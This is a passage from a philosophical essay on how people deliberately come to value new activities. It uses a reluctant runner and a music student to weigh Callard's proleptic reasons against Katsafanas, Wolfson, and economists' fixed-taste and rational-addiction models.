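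Bruxvoort concludes that resolutions are somewhat useful but unreliable, and that the best protection against temptation is to want to do what one has resolved to do. Someone who enjoys running and resolves to finish a marathon will probably have an easier time training than a couch potato who has accepted a dare. This is plausible, but it doesn't help the early runner much, because he lacks a strong desire to run.

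Her practical advice is more helpful to him. A person trying to love running might listen to her favorite dance music while she runs. If the music is worth +2, it makes up for the missing pleasure of the outdoors, and the total for a wet evening is +1 again. The resolution is then needed less. Bruxvoort adds that music alone may produce only an association between running and something pleasant. She thinks that to find running good, a person also has to pay attention to it, and may then come to appreciate things like the simple joy of movement.

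The value of training, a resolution and some dance music can get the runner through the winter without a proleptic reason. Callard would probably not object. She classifies Holton's theory as one of self-cultivation, in which an earlier self settles what a later self should do. A resolution can help a man carry out a plan to come to love running, but he must have had some reason to make the plan.

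### Why he wanted to love running

A man with no wish to love running could go on the same runs with the same numbers in the table. So the numbers show why each run was worthwhile, but not why the runner also wanted to come to love running.

The simplest explanation is that the runner had a second-order desire to want running more because of ordinary benefits. Callard accepts such desires. In her 2017 essay, she lists taking up regular jogging to have more energy as an example of self-cultivation. If the runner's aim was like that, Callard and Katsafanas agree that it was rational and needed no proleptic reason. They could still disagree about whether he ended up with a new value.

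But the ordinary benefits justify less of his aim than one might expect. In the table, the value of a run rises by 7 points, but 5 of those come from the drop in discomfort, which he would get by becoming fit even if he never came to love running. A fit runner who is indifferent to running itself gets +6 from each run, and one who loves it gets +8.

The two also behave differently when the extraneous features are missing. Without fresh air, a clear head or a challenge, the indifferent runner is at −1 and stays at home, while the one who loves running is at +1 and goes out. But someone who cares only about those benefits has little reason to want to be a person who runs without them. At most, he might want to keep fit for days when they are available. The benefits give him a good reason to want running to be easier, but only a weak reason to want to run for its own sake.

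Enjoyment is a better candidate. Katsafanas says he wanted to enjoy running, and a man who spends several hours a week on something he detests has an obvious reason to wish he liked it. He already cares about enjoying his life, so this is clearly a present reason. And to enjoy the running itself, rather than the scenery, he has to find something in it to enjoy.

One might object that a desire for enjoyment is too general. The philosopher L. A. Paul suggests that it may be rational to make a life-changing choice if one has a higher-order preference for having new preferences. Callard calls this reason "paradoxically promiscuous", because it would be just as good a reason to emigrate as to have a child. Similarly, a desire to enjoy more things would be just as good a reason to learn to love opera.

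The runner can answer this easily. He already runs and likes several things that come with running, so learning to enjoy it would improve hours he will spend on it anyway. He has no such connection to opera. People who start from nothing, or nearly nothing, can't give this answer, and the general desire does seem too general to explain their choice.

Another objection is that enjoyment is the wrong kind of reason for a desire. *Desire's Own Reasons* separates considerations that bear on a desire because of what desires are from those that don't. Suppose an uncle offers his nephew a thousand dollars if he can make himself want to eat gravel. The nephew has a good reason to make himself want it, but the money doesn't make gravel worth eating. Similarly, a man's evenings might be happier if he loved running, but this doesn't show that running is worth loving.

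I think the runner can escape this difficulty because he doesn't need the same reason throughout.

His wish to enjoy running gives him a reason to run, to play music and to pay attention. As he runs, he gets fitter and learns what it is like to control his own fatigue. He finds this control in running, so it gives him a reason of the right kind to want to run. The nephew would find nothing comparable in chewing gravel, however long he did it.

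On this account, the second-order desire does fill most of the gap. Ordinary benefits make it rational for the runner to try to love running, and what he discovers along the way makes it rational to love it. He never has to act on a reason he can't yet grasp. Even if he had discovered nothing to enjoy and ended up fit but indifferent to running, his effort would still have been reasonable.

It doesn't cover someone who wants to love running because she thinks it is worth loving, and not because she would enjoy it. Callard expects her opponents to say that such a person already appreciates the activity a little, and that this explains why she goes further. She answers that relying on so little appreciation is like standing in "the spongy mud of a swamp", while a self-cultivator stands on something firm. She admits that repeating her distinction won't persuade anyone who rejects it. Katsafanas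 could reply that even slight appreciation, at +1, is more than none and is enough to support a small change.

But in the table, none of the early +1 comes from running itself, except whatever part of the challenge belongs to running. The runner gets nothing from control over fatigue at that stage, and everything else in favor of running is extraneous. The phrase "almost entirely" allows that he slightly appreciated running from the start. If he did, the early column is missing a small positive number.

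## The view that a mild desire already grasps part of the value

If the runner liked running a little from the start, that liking may have mattered more than its weight in the total suggests. Wolfson thinks people who set out to deepen a desire usually have a *partial grasp* of the value they are after, an incomplete but real acquaintance with what is good about it. This acquaintance makes them want more, and it grows as they get more.

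On this view, a person can rationally deepen a mild desire without a reason that only her future self could understand, so Wolfson sides with Katsafanas against Callard. But Katsafanas accepts any reason she already has, including wanting fresh air, while Wolfson expects to find the reason in the activity itself.

The idea also casts doubt on a step in Callard's argument, that a little music is enough to satisfy a mild desire for music. A woman who hears a string quartet and suspects that she is missing much of the music won't get what she wants from ten more minutes of listening in the same way. She has to become a better listener, and her desire for music will probably get stronger as she does.

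Callard could reply that the stronger desire is only a side effect, as she could about the man reading about the Ottoman Empire. Wolfson would probably accept that, since he thinks people like the one in the music example are mostly interested in music, not in the state of their own desires.

### Respecting something without wanting it

Wolfson complains that Callard's aspirants never seem to want what they are pursuing, though they believe it is valuable and reproach themselves for not appreciating it. He sees this in Alcibiades, whom Callard treats as torn between philosophy and honor. Alcibiades says that nothing matters more to him than becoming the best man he can be, and he offers to sleep with Socrates in exchange for wisdom. Socrates suggests that they think things through together instead. Alcibiades ignores the suggestion and goes on to complain that they never had sex. Wolfson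 concludes that Alcibiades was pursuing Socrates, and that he believed in philosophy without having any feel for it.

Callard also writes that aspirants have to be somewhat preoccupied with themselves. A would-be music lover has to listen to the music while checking whether she is listening properly. Wolfson does not recognize this description. Callard counts making a friend as a case of aspiration, but someone who spends dinner monitoring her own capacity for friendship will be a poor companion. People who have just fallen in love also don't have to ignore signs of their own boredom.

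This is a good objection for friendship and love, but a weaker one for things that take training. A beginner on the violin has to watch her own bowing, and someone who has trouble following a symphony may need to notice when her mind wanders. She can do that and still be interested in the music.

Callard often says that the aspirant has a partial grasp of the value, but when she explains this, she describes a reason with two sides. Wolfson also objects to this explanation, arguing that the two sides are really two reasons and that the student has only one of them, such as the grade. The student lacks the other, which is the value of music as she will someday know it. Wolfson calls this missing reason a placeholder. Someone who has read the first forty pages of a novel knows part of it, but the student is more like someone who owns an unopened copy because friends say it's wonderful, and who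 knows only that there is something in it to know.

Callard could answer that by "proleptic reason" she just means an incomplete grasp of the value, so she and Wolfson hardly disagree. But their accounts differ about a student who drops out after a month. If the student enrolled because a piece of music had intrigued her, Wolfson can say that she had a good reason to enroll and then found she wasn't so interested. For Callard, whether someone has a proleptic reason depends partly on whether she is capable of finishing, so the dropout may never have had one. Wolfson's verdict is closer to how people usually talk about classes they have dropped.

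Wolfson also thinks Callard exaggerates the aspirant's ignorance. She argues that a medical student knows too little about what doctors do to simply aim at helping people, and so can only aim at learning what that goal amounts to. Wolfson points out that many young adults have bandaged a sibling or looked after a sick friend. Someone who has eaten a Provençal stew in a restaurant and wants to make it at home has to learn the recipe first, but her goal is still the stew.

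### Two descriptions of the music student

Wolfson describes Callard's music student twice, in two different ways, and argues that neither version of her needs a proleptic reason.

In one version she is interested in music. Perhaps a piece once absorbed her, or she read a critic who had clearly heard more in a performance than she had. She may have been baffled, put off and intrigued at once, as Wolfson was when he first heard modern free improvisation. If someone asks why she is taking the class, she can say she has been curious since hearing a certain piece, or that she likes music fine but can tell there is more to like. Wolfson sees nothing inadequate about these learner's reasons, and no cause for her to find them puzzling.

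She gets bored with her homework sometimes, like anyone else. She may reward herself for finishing it, but mainly she tries to get back into the frame of mind she was in when she signed up, for instance by playing the piece that first caught her attention. If that doesn't work, she may decide that music isn't for her.

The other version keeps more of Callard's details, including the chocolate and the struggle to stay awake. This student takes almost no pleasure in music and feels guilty about it. She is taking the class to correct a fault in herself, and Wolfson says her motives would fit stamp collecting or snail racing just as well. This motive isn't flattering, but she has it now, and it is strong. So at least one of her desires rests on dissatisfaction with herself, which contradicts Callard's claim that they all rest on a weak appreciation of music.

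Wolfson admits that people take up projects for this sort of reason, and that he has too. At least sometimes, he realized partway through that he didn't care about any of it.

A third student might enjoy music faintly and feel no guilt, but believe there is more to it because people she admires are absorbed by it. Wolfson mentions admired listeners as one way for an interest to begin. Watching a friend enjoy a quartet is evidence that the quartet is worth getting to know, but it doesn't acquaint her with the quartet itself. If this evidence is most of what she has, she is close to the position of the woman with the unopened novel. She still doesn't need a proleptic reason, because Katsafanas counts the example of people one respects as an ordinary reason. But her justification for pursuing music then comes mainly from that ordinary reason and very little from her partial grasp of music's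 value.

### Diotima and Aristotle on learning what is good

The idea of a state between having and lacking goes back at least to Plato's *Symposium* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925). In it, Socrates gets Agathon to agree that people desire only what they lack. He explains that a healthy man who says he wants to be healthy means he wants to stay healthy in the future. This claim about desire makes it hard to see how anyone could begin to seek wisdom, since a person who lacked it completely might not know there was anything to want.

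Socrates then recounts what he learned about love from a woman named Diotima. She told him that the wise do not seek wisdom, because they already have it, and neither do the ignorant, because they are satisfied with themselves. The people who seek it are in between, and so is Love. In the story Plato has her tell, Love is the son of Poverty and Resource. He is always poor and sleeps in doorways, but he keeps scheming to get what is beautiful and good. She also gives a plainer example of an in-between state, which is a correct opinion held by someone who can't give a reason for it. The opinion is true, so it isn't ignorance, but without a reason it isn't knowledge either.

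Wolfson thinks that Callard can imagine being ignorant and being wise but not being a lover of wisdom. Still, Callard's account fits part of Diotima's. Diotima's seekers have to feel that they lack something, and *Proleptic Reasons* describes a person who is aware of a defect in her appreciation and feels a need to improve it. Callard's student therefore shares the lack that Love inherits from his mother, Poverty, but Wolfson objects that she seems to have none of the resourcefulness he inherits from his father.

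Diotima then describes a lover's progress from loving the beauty of a single boy to loving Beauty itself. For a more everyday account of learning to value something, Wolfson turns to Myles Burnyeat's *Aristotle on learning to be good* (1980), which asks how practice could teach anyone what is good. Aristotle distinguishes "the that" from "the because", or knowing that something is so from understanding why. Parents can tell a child that it is just to share, and the child may believe them. But according to Burnyeat, the child hasn't really learned that sharing is good until she has come to love it and take pleasure in it, which takes time and practice. Even then, she may be unable to say why it is good.

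Burnyeat says the same about skiing, in a passage that Wolfson quotes. A person can learn from others, in a weak sense, that skiing is enjoyable. In the strong sense, Burnyeat writes, I learn it "only by trying it myself and coming to enjoy it". So learning to enjoy something is not sharply different from learning that it is enjoyable. This makes the idea of a partial grasp fairly exact. A listener who enjoys a change of key without knowing why it works has some of "the that" but none of "the because".

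But the skier learns by *coming* to enjoy skiing. While she is still cold, wet and frightened, she has only other people's word that it is enjoyable. Burnyeat's account therefore better explains how her grasp of skiing's value grows once she enjoys it than how she comes to enjoy it.

Howard Curzer, in *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue* (2002), rejects Burnyeat's reading of Aristotle. If learners can enjoy good acts in the right way only when they choose them for their own sake, enjoyment can't be what teaches them to choose that way. Curzer thinks Aristotle's learners improve mainly through pain, first from punishment and later from shame and regret. Wolfson's guilty music student might improve in this way.

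Curzer allows that games are different, because for most people skill is enough to enjoy a game, and practice brings skill. Running seems more like a game in this respect than like justice or courage, so Burnyeat may be right about runners even if he is wrong about Aristotle. But if skill is enough, a person could come to enjoy running without any prior taste for it.

### How experience corrects a desire

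*Desire’s Own Reasons* gives a more detailed account of how desires change through learning. It distinguishes satisfying a desire from satisfying the person who has it. A man who wants a certain kind of ice cream and gets it has satisfied his desire, even if the ice cream disappoints him. The paper argues that a desire meets its own standard when getting the thing would satisfy the person too. The reasons that properly bear on a desire are whatever explains why getting the thing would satisfy the person. For example, if the dill makes a mushroom soup satisfying, the dill is a reason to want the soup.

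This standard is supposed to come from the way desires normally change. Someone who wants a thing expects to find it satisfying. Her desire tends to weaken if the thing keeps disappointing her, and gets stronger if it turns out as she hoped. If it is better than she expected, an existing desire may grow or a new one form. Eating ice cream ends tonight's craving, but if it was good, she is more likely to want some next week.

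According to *Desire's Own Reasons*, this process happens largely regardless of whether people want their desires to change. So a man's second-order desire to love running can get him to go running, but whether he comes to love it depends more on what he finds on the run.

People can also test a desire in imagination. In an experiment the paper cites, Gaesser, Shimura and Cikara found that people who imagined helping someone said they were more willing to help, whether that person belonged to their own group or to another. Other studies have found that food cravings get stronger when people imagine eating food that seems appealing. But willingness and craving are very different from coming to love an activity for its own sake. People also often predict their future feelings badly. The early runner would have found such a prediction especially hard, since he would have had to imagine a control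 over fatigue that he had never felt.

The theory fits Wolfson's view well, because it allows a person's first experience of something to guide her toward more of it. But it doesn't require her initial desire to involve a grasp of anything. If an experience that is better than expected can create a desire, she may have no desire for the thing at the start.

It also provides little protection against value drift. Experience corrects a desire by the standard of what satisfies the person at the time, and that standard may have changed. A man who now skips family weddings to run marathons will get no warning from this process as long as the marathons satisfy him. *Desire's Own Reasons* accepts that people can have reasons of this kind even for reprehensible desires.

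### What the reluctant runner could have grasped

Wolfson doesn't discuss Katsafanas's runner, but his view suggests that the best candidate for a partial grasp is the runner's liking for the challenge. From the start, Katsafanas liked the challenges of running, and he later enjoyed holding to his course despite pain and being in control of his fatigue. He seems to have learned more exactly what he had liked at first. He says he hadn't noticed these later pleasures before, but a person can like a soup for its dill before she notices the dill.

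A clear mind may be another part of running's value that Katsafanas's mild desire already grasped. He liked being able to "engage only with what was immediate". If the effort of a long run kept his attention on the next hill, then his clear mind was partly a feature of running, and sitting on a bench would not have given him quite the same thing.

Callard has a strong reply in the case of the runner, who hated running and wanted to stop at every moment of every run. Someone learning to enjoy skiing gets some of the pleasure while she skis, but the runner doesn't report getting any while he ran. If experience corrects desires, these unpleasant runs should have weakened his desire until he gave up. He kept going anyway, and he was trying to want running itself. Callard could naturally say that he was reaching for a value he could not yet feel.

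This reply isn't decisive, because a person can want something to stop and still like something about it. People watching a frightening film may want to leave the whole time and be glad afterward that they stayed. *Desire's Own Reasons* also argues that satisfaction is not the same as pleasure, and that relief alone can be satisfying. The runner might have come home satisfied from an unpleasant run, and this could have strengthened his desire to go again.

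But it is not clear what such a man would be satisfied with. People are often pleased to have cleaned the oven even though they don't like cleaning ovens. If another task that was just as hard and took just as long would have pleased him equally, he had a taste for hard tasks, and running was only one way to satisfy it. If he already preferred the difficulty of running to other kinds, he had begun to grasp something about running in particular. Katsafanas's recollection doesn't settle which was the case.

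His attitude could also have improved without any such taste. Suppose he expected a run to be dreadful and it was merely bad. If feelings adjust to experience, he would have dreaded the next one a little less.

His hatred of running therefore counts against Wolfson's view more than it supports Callard's. Even if he had no taste for running at all, Katsafanas can explain the early runs by the air, the quiet and his wish to enjoy how he spent his time.

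The runner's aim is also a problem for Wolfson. The interested music student wants music, and any change in her is a by-product. The runner deliberately tried to change what he enjoyed, which makes him more like the guilty student, except that he felt no guilt. Wolfson allows that someone can begin a project irrationally, with no real interest in it, and keep at it until he develops a desire that makes it rational to continue. The runner may have acquired his interest this way, but it was rational for him to start, since he was getting other things out of running.

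Wolfson's view works best when a person's first encounters with something give her a little of what she will later enjoy more fully, as is often true of music, wine and friendship. Wolfson thinks a music lover's final state may be much like her first, but stronger.

He doubts that the same is true of parenthood. People can babysit beforehand, but a babysitter goes home afterward, and many parents say that they changed all at once when they met their child. The view also does not fit a tired city dweller who dreams of starting a farm but has never spent a day on one. Wolfson questions whether such a person even wants to run a farm, let alone grasps what is good about it.

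How much of the value of running someone grasps at the start probably varies from person to person. Someone who loved racing other children around a playground may recognize part of that pleasure on her first run as an adult. But a beginner who is out of breath after two minutes doesn't yet know how it feels to run steadily for an hour, and she may have to get fitter before there is much in running for her to grasp.

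## The view that the deeper taste was always there and only skill has grown

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They would have said that a beginner who has to get fitter before she can enjoy running much already has the taste for it and lacks only the fitness.

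On this view, the runner always wanted something that running can provide, but at first he was bad at getting it. His desire never got stronger, so Callard's puzzle about how a mild desire could justify a stronger one doesn't arise.

### Dull hours as an investment

Stigler and Becker suppose that people want things they produce for themselves out of purchases, time and skill, rather than the purchases themselves, as older economic theory assumed. For example, a listener produces music appreciation by spending time on music, and how much she gets from an hour depends partly on her skill as a listener.

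A person's satisfaction is U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else she enjoys. The function U never changes. M depends on the time she gives to music and on S, her stock of training and experience. A larger S means each additional hour produces more appreciation, and S grows as she listens.

The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Marshall took this to be a change in the man himself. Stigler and Becker later argued that the man's taste stays the same, and that he listens more because appreciating music now takes him less time and effort.

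Suppose Callard's student Jane, who is choosing between music and psychology, has six terms left, and a psychology course is always worth 3 to her. Her first music course is worth 1, and each later one is worth 1 more than the one before. The numbers are invented.

| Term | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | **21** |
| Psychology | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **18** |

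Jane does better overall with music, even though psychology would be more fun for the first two terms. Her first music course is worth 2 points less to her than psychology, but it makes each of the five later music courses worth 1 point more. Stigler and Becker treat this later gain as the return on an investment and subtract it from the cost of listening now. So if Jane counts more than one term, decision theory doesn't have to favor going back to psychology, as Callard thinks it does.

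The table represents her taste only as the rate at which she would exchange points of music for points of psychology. That rate is one to one in both the first term and the last, while the number of points of music she gets from a term changes.

Katsafanas could accept all of this arithmetic, which resembles the runner's reasoning for going out on wet evenings. He would probably object only to the claim that the runner's tastes never changed.

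Psychology could be the better choice if Jane had less time or were impatient. With only four terms left, she would get 10 points from music and 12 from psychology. Stigler and Becker similarly expect people to build up a taste for music more when they are young, since older people have fewer years left to benefit from it. If Jane had six terms but valued each only four-fifths as much as the one before, music would be worth about 10.6 points to her and psychology about 11.1.

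More skill doesn't always mean more hours. A practiced listener may get from one quartet what used to take her a whole evening, and then do something else. According to Stigler and Becker, time spent on music is more likely to rise with experience if a person wants much more appreciation once it becomes easier to get. So someone could get far more out of running than before and still run less often.

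### Habits that strengthen themselves

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) apply the same idea to habits as different as heroin, cigarettes, religion and jogging. They use "rational" to mean that a person with stable preferences follows a consistent plan to get the most satisfaction over time. They call a person potentially addicted to something if using more of it now leads him to use more of it later.

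For this to happen, past use has to raise the value of a little more use in the present. Write k for the amount by which an extra unit of S, the stock that past use leaves behind, raises the value of one more unit of use. Then k must be greater than zero. This is necessary but not sufficient. In the simplified case that Becker and Murphy work out, the full condition is

(σ + 2δ) × k > m

Here σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, δ is the rate at which the effects of past use fade, and m is how quickly the value of extra stock falls as the stock grows. For a runner, k is how much more he gets from the next mile because he is fitter, and m is how quickly the value of extra fitness falls as he gets fitter. If m is large, getting fitter weakens his reason to invest in fitness, and he may run less even though he gets more from each mile.

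Suppose k is 4, m is 1 and σ is 0.05. If fitness fades quickly, with δ at 0.2, the left side is 1.8 and the habit strengthens itself. If δ is only 0.05, the left side is 0.6 and it doesn't. Slow fading weakens the habit because the fitness from today's run will last until much later, when he may already have plenty.

This condition can hold whether the stock makes the person better or worse off. Fitness makes a runner better off, while a history of heroin use leaves the user with less satisfaction from the same dose. In both cases, the next run or dose can matter more to the person than it did before. Becker and Murphy call jogging a beneficial addiction and heroin a harmful one, and they expect joggers to care about the future and drug addicts to care mostly about the present.

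A stronger pull toward something is therefore poor evidence that a person has become better at enjoying it. If we knew only that Katsafanas ran more often and felt restless on his days off, we couldn't tell which kind of habit he had. We would also need his report that he enjoyed running.

The theory also allows for a threshold. Someone whose stock is below it gradually gives up, while someone above it does more and more until the habit settles at a high level. Two people with the same tastes could then end up with one running marathons and the other not running at all, because a friend got one of them to run for the first two months. Becker and Murphy add that people often take up jogging after something upsetting, such as a divorce or the loss of a job. If the upset passes, the person may by then have built up enough stock to continue.

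### When new properties begin to count

In *Where do preferences come from?* (2010), the economist Franz Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List argue that a person's preferences depend on which properties of the options move her at the time and on a fixed ranking of combinations of those properties. On their account, her preferences change when different properties come to move her.

Suppose a woman choosing a cake ranks sweet and healthy first, then only healthy, then only sweet, then neither. If only sweetness moves her, she will prefer a sweet, unhealthy cake to a plain, healthy one. If health begins to move her as well, perhaps after an attack of gallstones, she will prefer the plain one. Her preference between the two cakes has changed, even though her ranking of the combinations is the same and she may have known all along which cake was healthy.

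The runner's later pleasure in controlling his fatigue fits either account. Stigler and Becker could say that he always had a taste for mastery, but that his early runs gave him hardly any mastery because he was too unfit. Dietrich and List could say that control over his fatigue became one of the properties that motivated him.

The two explanations probably fit different pleasures. His early runs were already painful, so he could have enjoyed holding his course through the pain even then, and what he responded to may have changed. But he couldn't notice control over his fatigue until he was fit enough to have some, so he may have had the taste for that pleasure all along.

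The accounts are also more alike than they look, since Dietrich and List keep something fixed too. They point out that their ranking of combinations could be treated as a stable preference between options *as the person perceives them*. A runner who sees a cold, painful hour ahead is then considering a different option from the one he considers when he sees an hour of controlled effort, and he may always have preferred the controlled effort to an evening at home. Dietrich and List conclude that psychology may have to decide between the two descriptions, because they differ about the person's mind but predict the same choices.

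### What would count against fixed tastes

If someone can redescribe every change of desire as a change of skill, it is hard to see what could show that tastes ever change. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof". They ask economists to judge it by its usefulness, and they complain that people who appeal to changing tastes have "endless degrees of freedom" to explain anything.

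Critics make much the same complaint about fixed tastes. An article in Mises Daily accuses Stigler and Becker of managing to "define changes in taste out of existence". Dabbs (2021) extends the method even to virtue in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, treating it as a kind of capital rather than a taste, so a liar who becomes honest might only have acquired a useful tool.

Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, argue that generality is no reason to prefer a fixed-taste model, because a model in which tastes may change covers everything a fixed-taste model covers and more. A fixed-taste model might still be simpler, but Stigler and Becker have to suppose that heroin users really want a commodity called euphoria and that followers of fashion really want social distinction, which makes their model somewhat less simple. Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference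 change*, replies that such suppositions "may well be as ad hoc as the assumptions about taste changes" that they replace.

Nothing the runner did could refute the claim that he had *some* fixed taste. A claim about a particular taste and a particular skill is easier to test. Suppose an economist says that the runner always wanted to master something difficult, and that the stock he built up was physical fitness. If so, he should be willing to give up running for swimming as soon as swimming offers him as much mastery for the same effort. If he feels he would lose something by switching, mastery in general was not all he wanted. If an injury stops him from running for a year, his desire to run should fade along with his fitness. If he comes back as breathless as a beginner and still loves running, that would be evidence against the economist's claim.

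The economist could save the claim by revising it to say that the runner always wanted mastery of fatigue *in running*, and perhaps that his stock includes some know-how that outlasts his fitness. But saying that he wanted this before he had ever run a mile seems to mean only that he would enjoy it once he was able to do it. Katsafanas could agree with that and still say that the runner came to want something new. Their remaining disagreement would mostly be about how to use the word "taste".

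Becker and Murphy propose a test that uses prices. Someone who plans ahead will cut back on a habit when he learns that it will become more expensive, while someone who responds only to his past use will wait until the price rises. For example, a runner who hears in January that his only park will close for good in June has less reason to build up his fitness in February.

Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, looked for this pattern among smokers. They estimated that a 10 percent price rise lasting one period reduces smoking by 3 percent in that period, about 0.7 percent in the period before and 1.5 percent in the period after. According to *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, younger and less educated people look ahead much less than others.

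In the cigarette study, smoking fell before the price rise, which suggests that some smokers plan ahead. This is weaker evidence that their tastes are fixed, because people whose tastes change can plan ahead too. A man who expects to crave cigarettes more if he keeps smoking, and who regards this as a change in what he wants, also has a reason to cut down before they become expensive.

Evidence about causes might be more useful than evidence about choices. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that heroin interferes with normal brain function, and that if preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if none of the user's basic preferences changed. Running is a less extreme case. Still, if researchers found that running had become rewarding by association, as Schroeder's account would suggest, this would favor the view that the runner acquired a new desire, even if his choices fit both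 views equally well.

Dietrich and List face a similar problem, since they could explain any change of preference by saying that a new property had begun to matter to the person. They answer that the model becomes testable once someone adds a limit. For example, if at most three properties can motivate a person at once, she can sort her options into no more than eight groups. If her choices distinguished more than eight, they would contradict the model with that limit.

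The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a further difficulty. Suppose a woman always picks coffee over peppermint tea, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. Her choices fit the hypothesis that she cares about red cups as well as they fit the one that she cares about the taste of coffee. Serving the coffee in a blue cup would help distinguish the two. For the runner, the treadmill in the basement would be a similar test.

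### Planning for a pleasure one has never had

Jane's sum depends on the numbers on the right-hand side of her table, and she has never heard a symphony that was worth 6 to her. Callard would say that an aspirant can't know those numbers.

However, Jane needs to know only how much she would enjoy music later, not what enjoying it would be like. People often have good evidence that a dish is delicious without being able to imagine its taste. If Stigler and Becker are right that tastes are much the same in everyone, she can learn how much from experienced listeners, because with their training she would enjoy music about as much as they do. If tastes differ, the listeners' enjoyment is weaker evidence of her own. Stigler and Becker themselves say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

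Jane can also try music and stop. Suppose that for some people a music course is never worth more than 1 point, and that she will know by the end of her second term whether she is one of them. If she is, she goes back to psychology and ends up with 14 points instead of 18; otherwise she ends up with 21. Trying music is worth it only if her chance of success is better than four in seven. But if she has ten terms and music keeps improving at the same rate, success is worth 25 points more than psychology, and a chance of one in seven is enough.

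Orphanides and Zervos (1995), in *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret*, developed a theory of this kind for harmful habits. In it, people have stable preferences but don't know how much an addictive good will harm them. They start with a guess and improve it by using the good. Some become addicted and regret it, even though each choice was the best one given their beliefs at the time.

The runner's position was harder in one respect, because it seems not to have occurred to him that he might enjoy controlling his fatigue. He therefore couldn't have assigned that outcome a probability. Dietrich and List point out that this is a problem for any attempt to treat all preference changes as ordinary learning, because a person can't become more confident of an outcome she has never considered. The runner could still have guessed that he would find *something* to enjoy, since other runners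 evidently do. That guess would have been enough for a rough plan, but he couldn't have said much about what he was planning for, which is close to how Callard describes Jane.

The economists' explanation of people's behavior can work even if people don't do such sums consciously. But that doesn't settle whether the runner was rational. If he had no grounds for expecting running to improve, and it did, he was lucky, even though he behaved like someone who had calculated well. A person with nobody to ask and no similar experience has very little to put in the table.

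If the economists are right, value drift in the strict sense never happens. When a man misses family weddings to run marathons, they would say that running now takes him less effort for the same satisfaction, so he gets more of his satisfaction from it. His tastes are the same as when he started, so if he foresaw this outcome, he chose it by those tastes, and if it would have horrified him, he made a bad forecast.

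But calling this a bad forecast assumes that his tastes were the same at both times, and his earlier horror is some reason to doubt that. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note a similar limit in formal models of AI systems that influence their users, since adding a person's changing outlook to the description of the situation doesn't settle which outlook should be used to judge it.

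## Whether the runner gains a new value or works out an old one

Callard and Katsafanas, unlike the economists, agree that people sometimes acquire new values on purpose. But Callard distinguishes two kinds of deliberate self-change and thinks only one of them requires proleptic reasons. If the runner's change is of the other kind, it is not a counterexample to her theory.

### The gym and the running path

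Callard uses "self-cultivation" for self-change that needs only ordinary reasons, such as when a woman joins a gym for her health and hopes to come to like exercise. In an interview for 18Forty's *How to Change Ourselves and Our Lives*, Callard says that such a person already fully understands why health is good. In a 2017 essay, Callard writes that a self-cultivator becomes a more coherent version of who she was before, whereas an aspirant acquires new values.

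The runner looks a lot like the woman at the gym. He already knew why fresh air and a clear head were good, and coming to like running helped him get them. He also became more coherent, since he no longer spent hours on something he detested. On this reading he is a self-cultivator, and Callard can agree with everything Katsafanas writes about him.

Katsafanas's best answer is that Callard's claim about deepening was about desires in general. She was discussing music, but her reasoning would apply equally to a desire for running or soup. Katsafanas points out that the runner's other desires could explain why his mild desire to run deepened, even though that desire could not. So the fact that a desire can't explain its own deepening doesn't show that anyone needs a proleptic reason.

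Callard can grant this too, because self-cultivators always rely on other desires. She has to claim that aspirants have no other desires that would suffice, because the value they are after is new to them. The runner is harder to dismiss than the woman at the gym. She would be satisfied with an inclination to exercise, but he wanted to love running itself, and he came to love it for things he hadn't noticed before.

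Going to the gym can also fall on either side of Callard's distinction. The blog post *Agnes Callard' & Alcibiades as aspirant* (2021) quotes her introduction, where joining a gym to become "more attuned to values of healthy living" is an example of aspiration. If one woman goes because she wants exercise to be less of a chore, and another because she suspects there is something good about a healthy life that she hasn't yet understood, Callard would call only the second an aspirant.

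### The dilemma about ends and means

To argue that self-cultivation can't produce new values, Callard adapts an argument from the philosopher Galen Strawson, who held that people can't be responsible for what they do because they can't create the characters they act from. If a person's new value follows from her old ones, Callard argues, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, it came to her by accident or from outside, so she didn't bring it about herself.

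She works through the dilemma with an end, E, and a means to it, M:

1. A person values E, sees that M is the means to E, and comes to value M. She has found a new means but no new end.
2. Suppose instead that she used to hate M. Getting over her hatred would be a real change in her ends. But seeing that M leads to E doesn't explain this change, since she could have given up E instead.
3. Perhaps she cared about E more than she hated M, or had some other value that favored keeping E. Then her old values settled the matter, and she has again only worked out their consequences.
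4. Perhaps nothing settled it, and she took up M on a whim. Then her new self is the product of chance. Strawson calls a person who succeeds in this way "merely lucky".

The runner fits the second and third steps closely. He wanted air, quiet and a challenge, and he hated running, which was how he got them. He kept running because he cared about them more than he hated it, by 7 points to 6 in the invented numbers used earlier. Callard could say he was acting on values he already had.

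Working out what her old values require could take a person years and leave her very different, so it might seem unfair to deny that she has changed herself just because she started from values she already had. Callard allows for this but asks how she acquired the old values. If she derived them from still older ones, the same question arises about those. As we go back through her life, we find selves that are less and less able to create anything, and eventually no self at all.

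Callard thinks that several well-known accounts of self-change run into this difficulty. Michael Bratman suggests that when a person's values leave a choice open, she can commit herself to one option and let that commitment guide her later choices. In Sartre's example, a young man has to choose between staying with his mother and fighting for his country. Callard says that if he chooses his mother, his choice is not arbitrary only because he already cared about her. Joseph Raz compares taking on a goal to making a promise. A father who has foolishly promised his son fireworks may now have a duty to provide them, but Callard asks why he made the promise in the first place.

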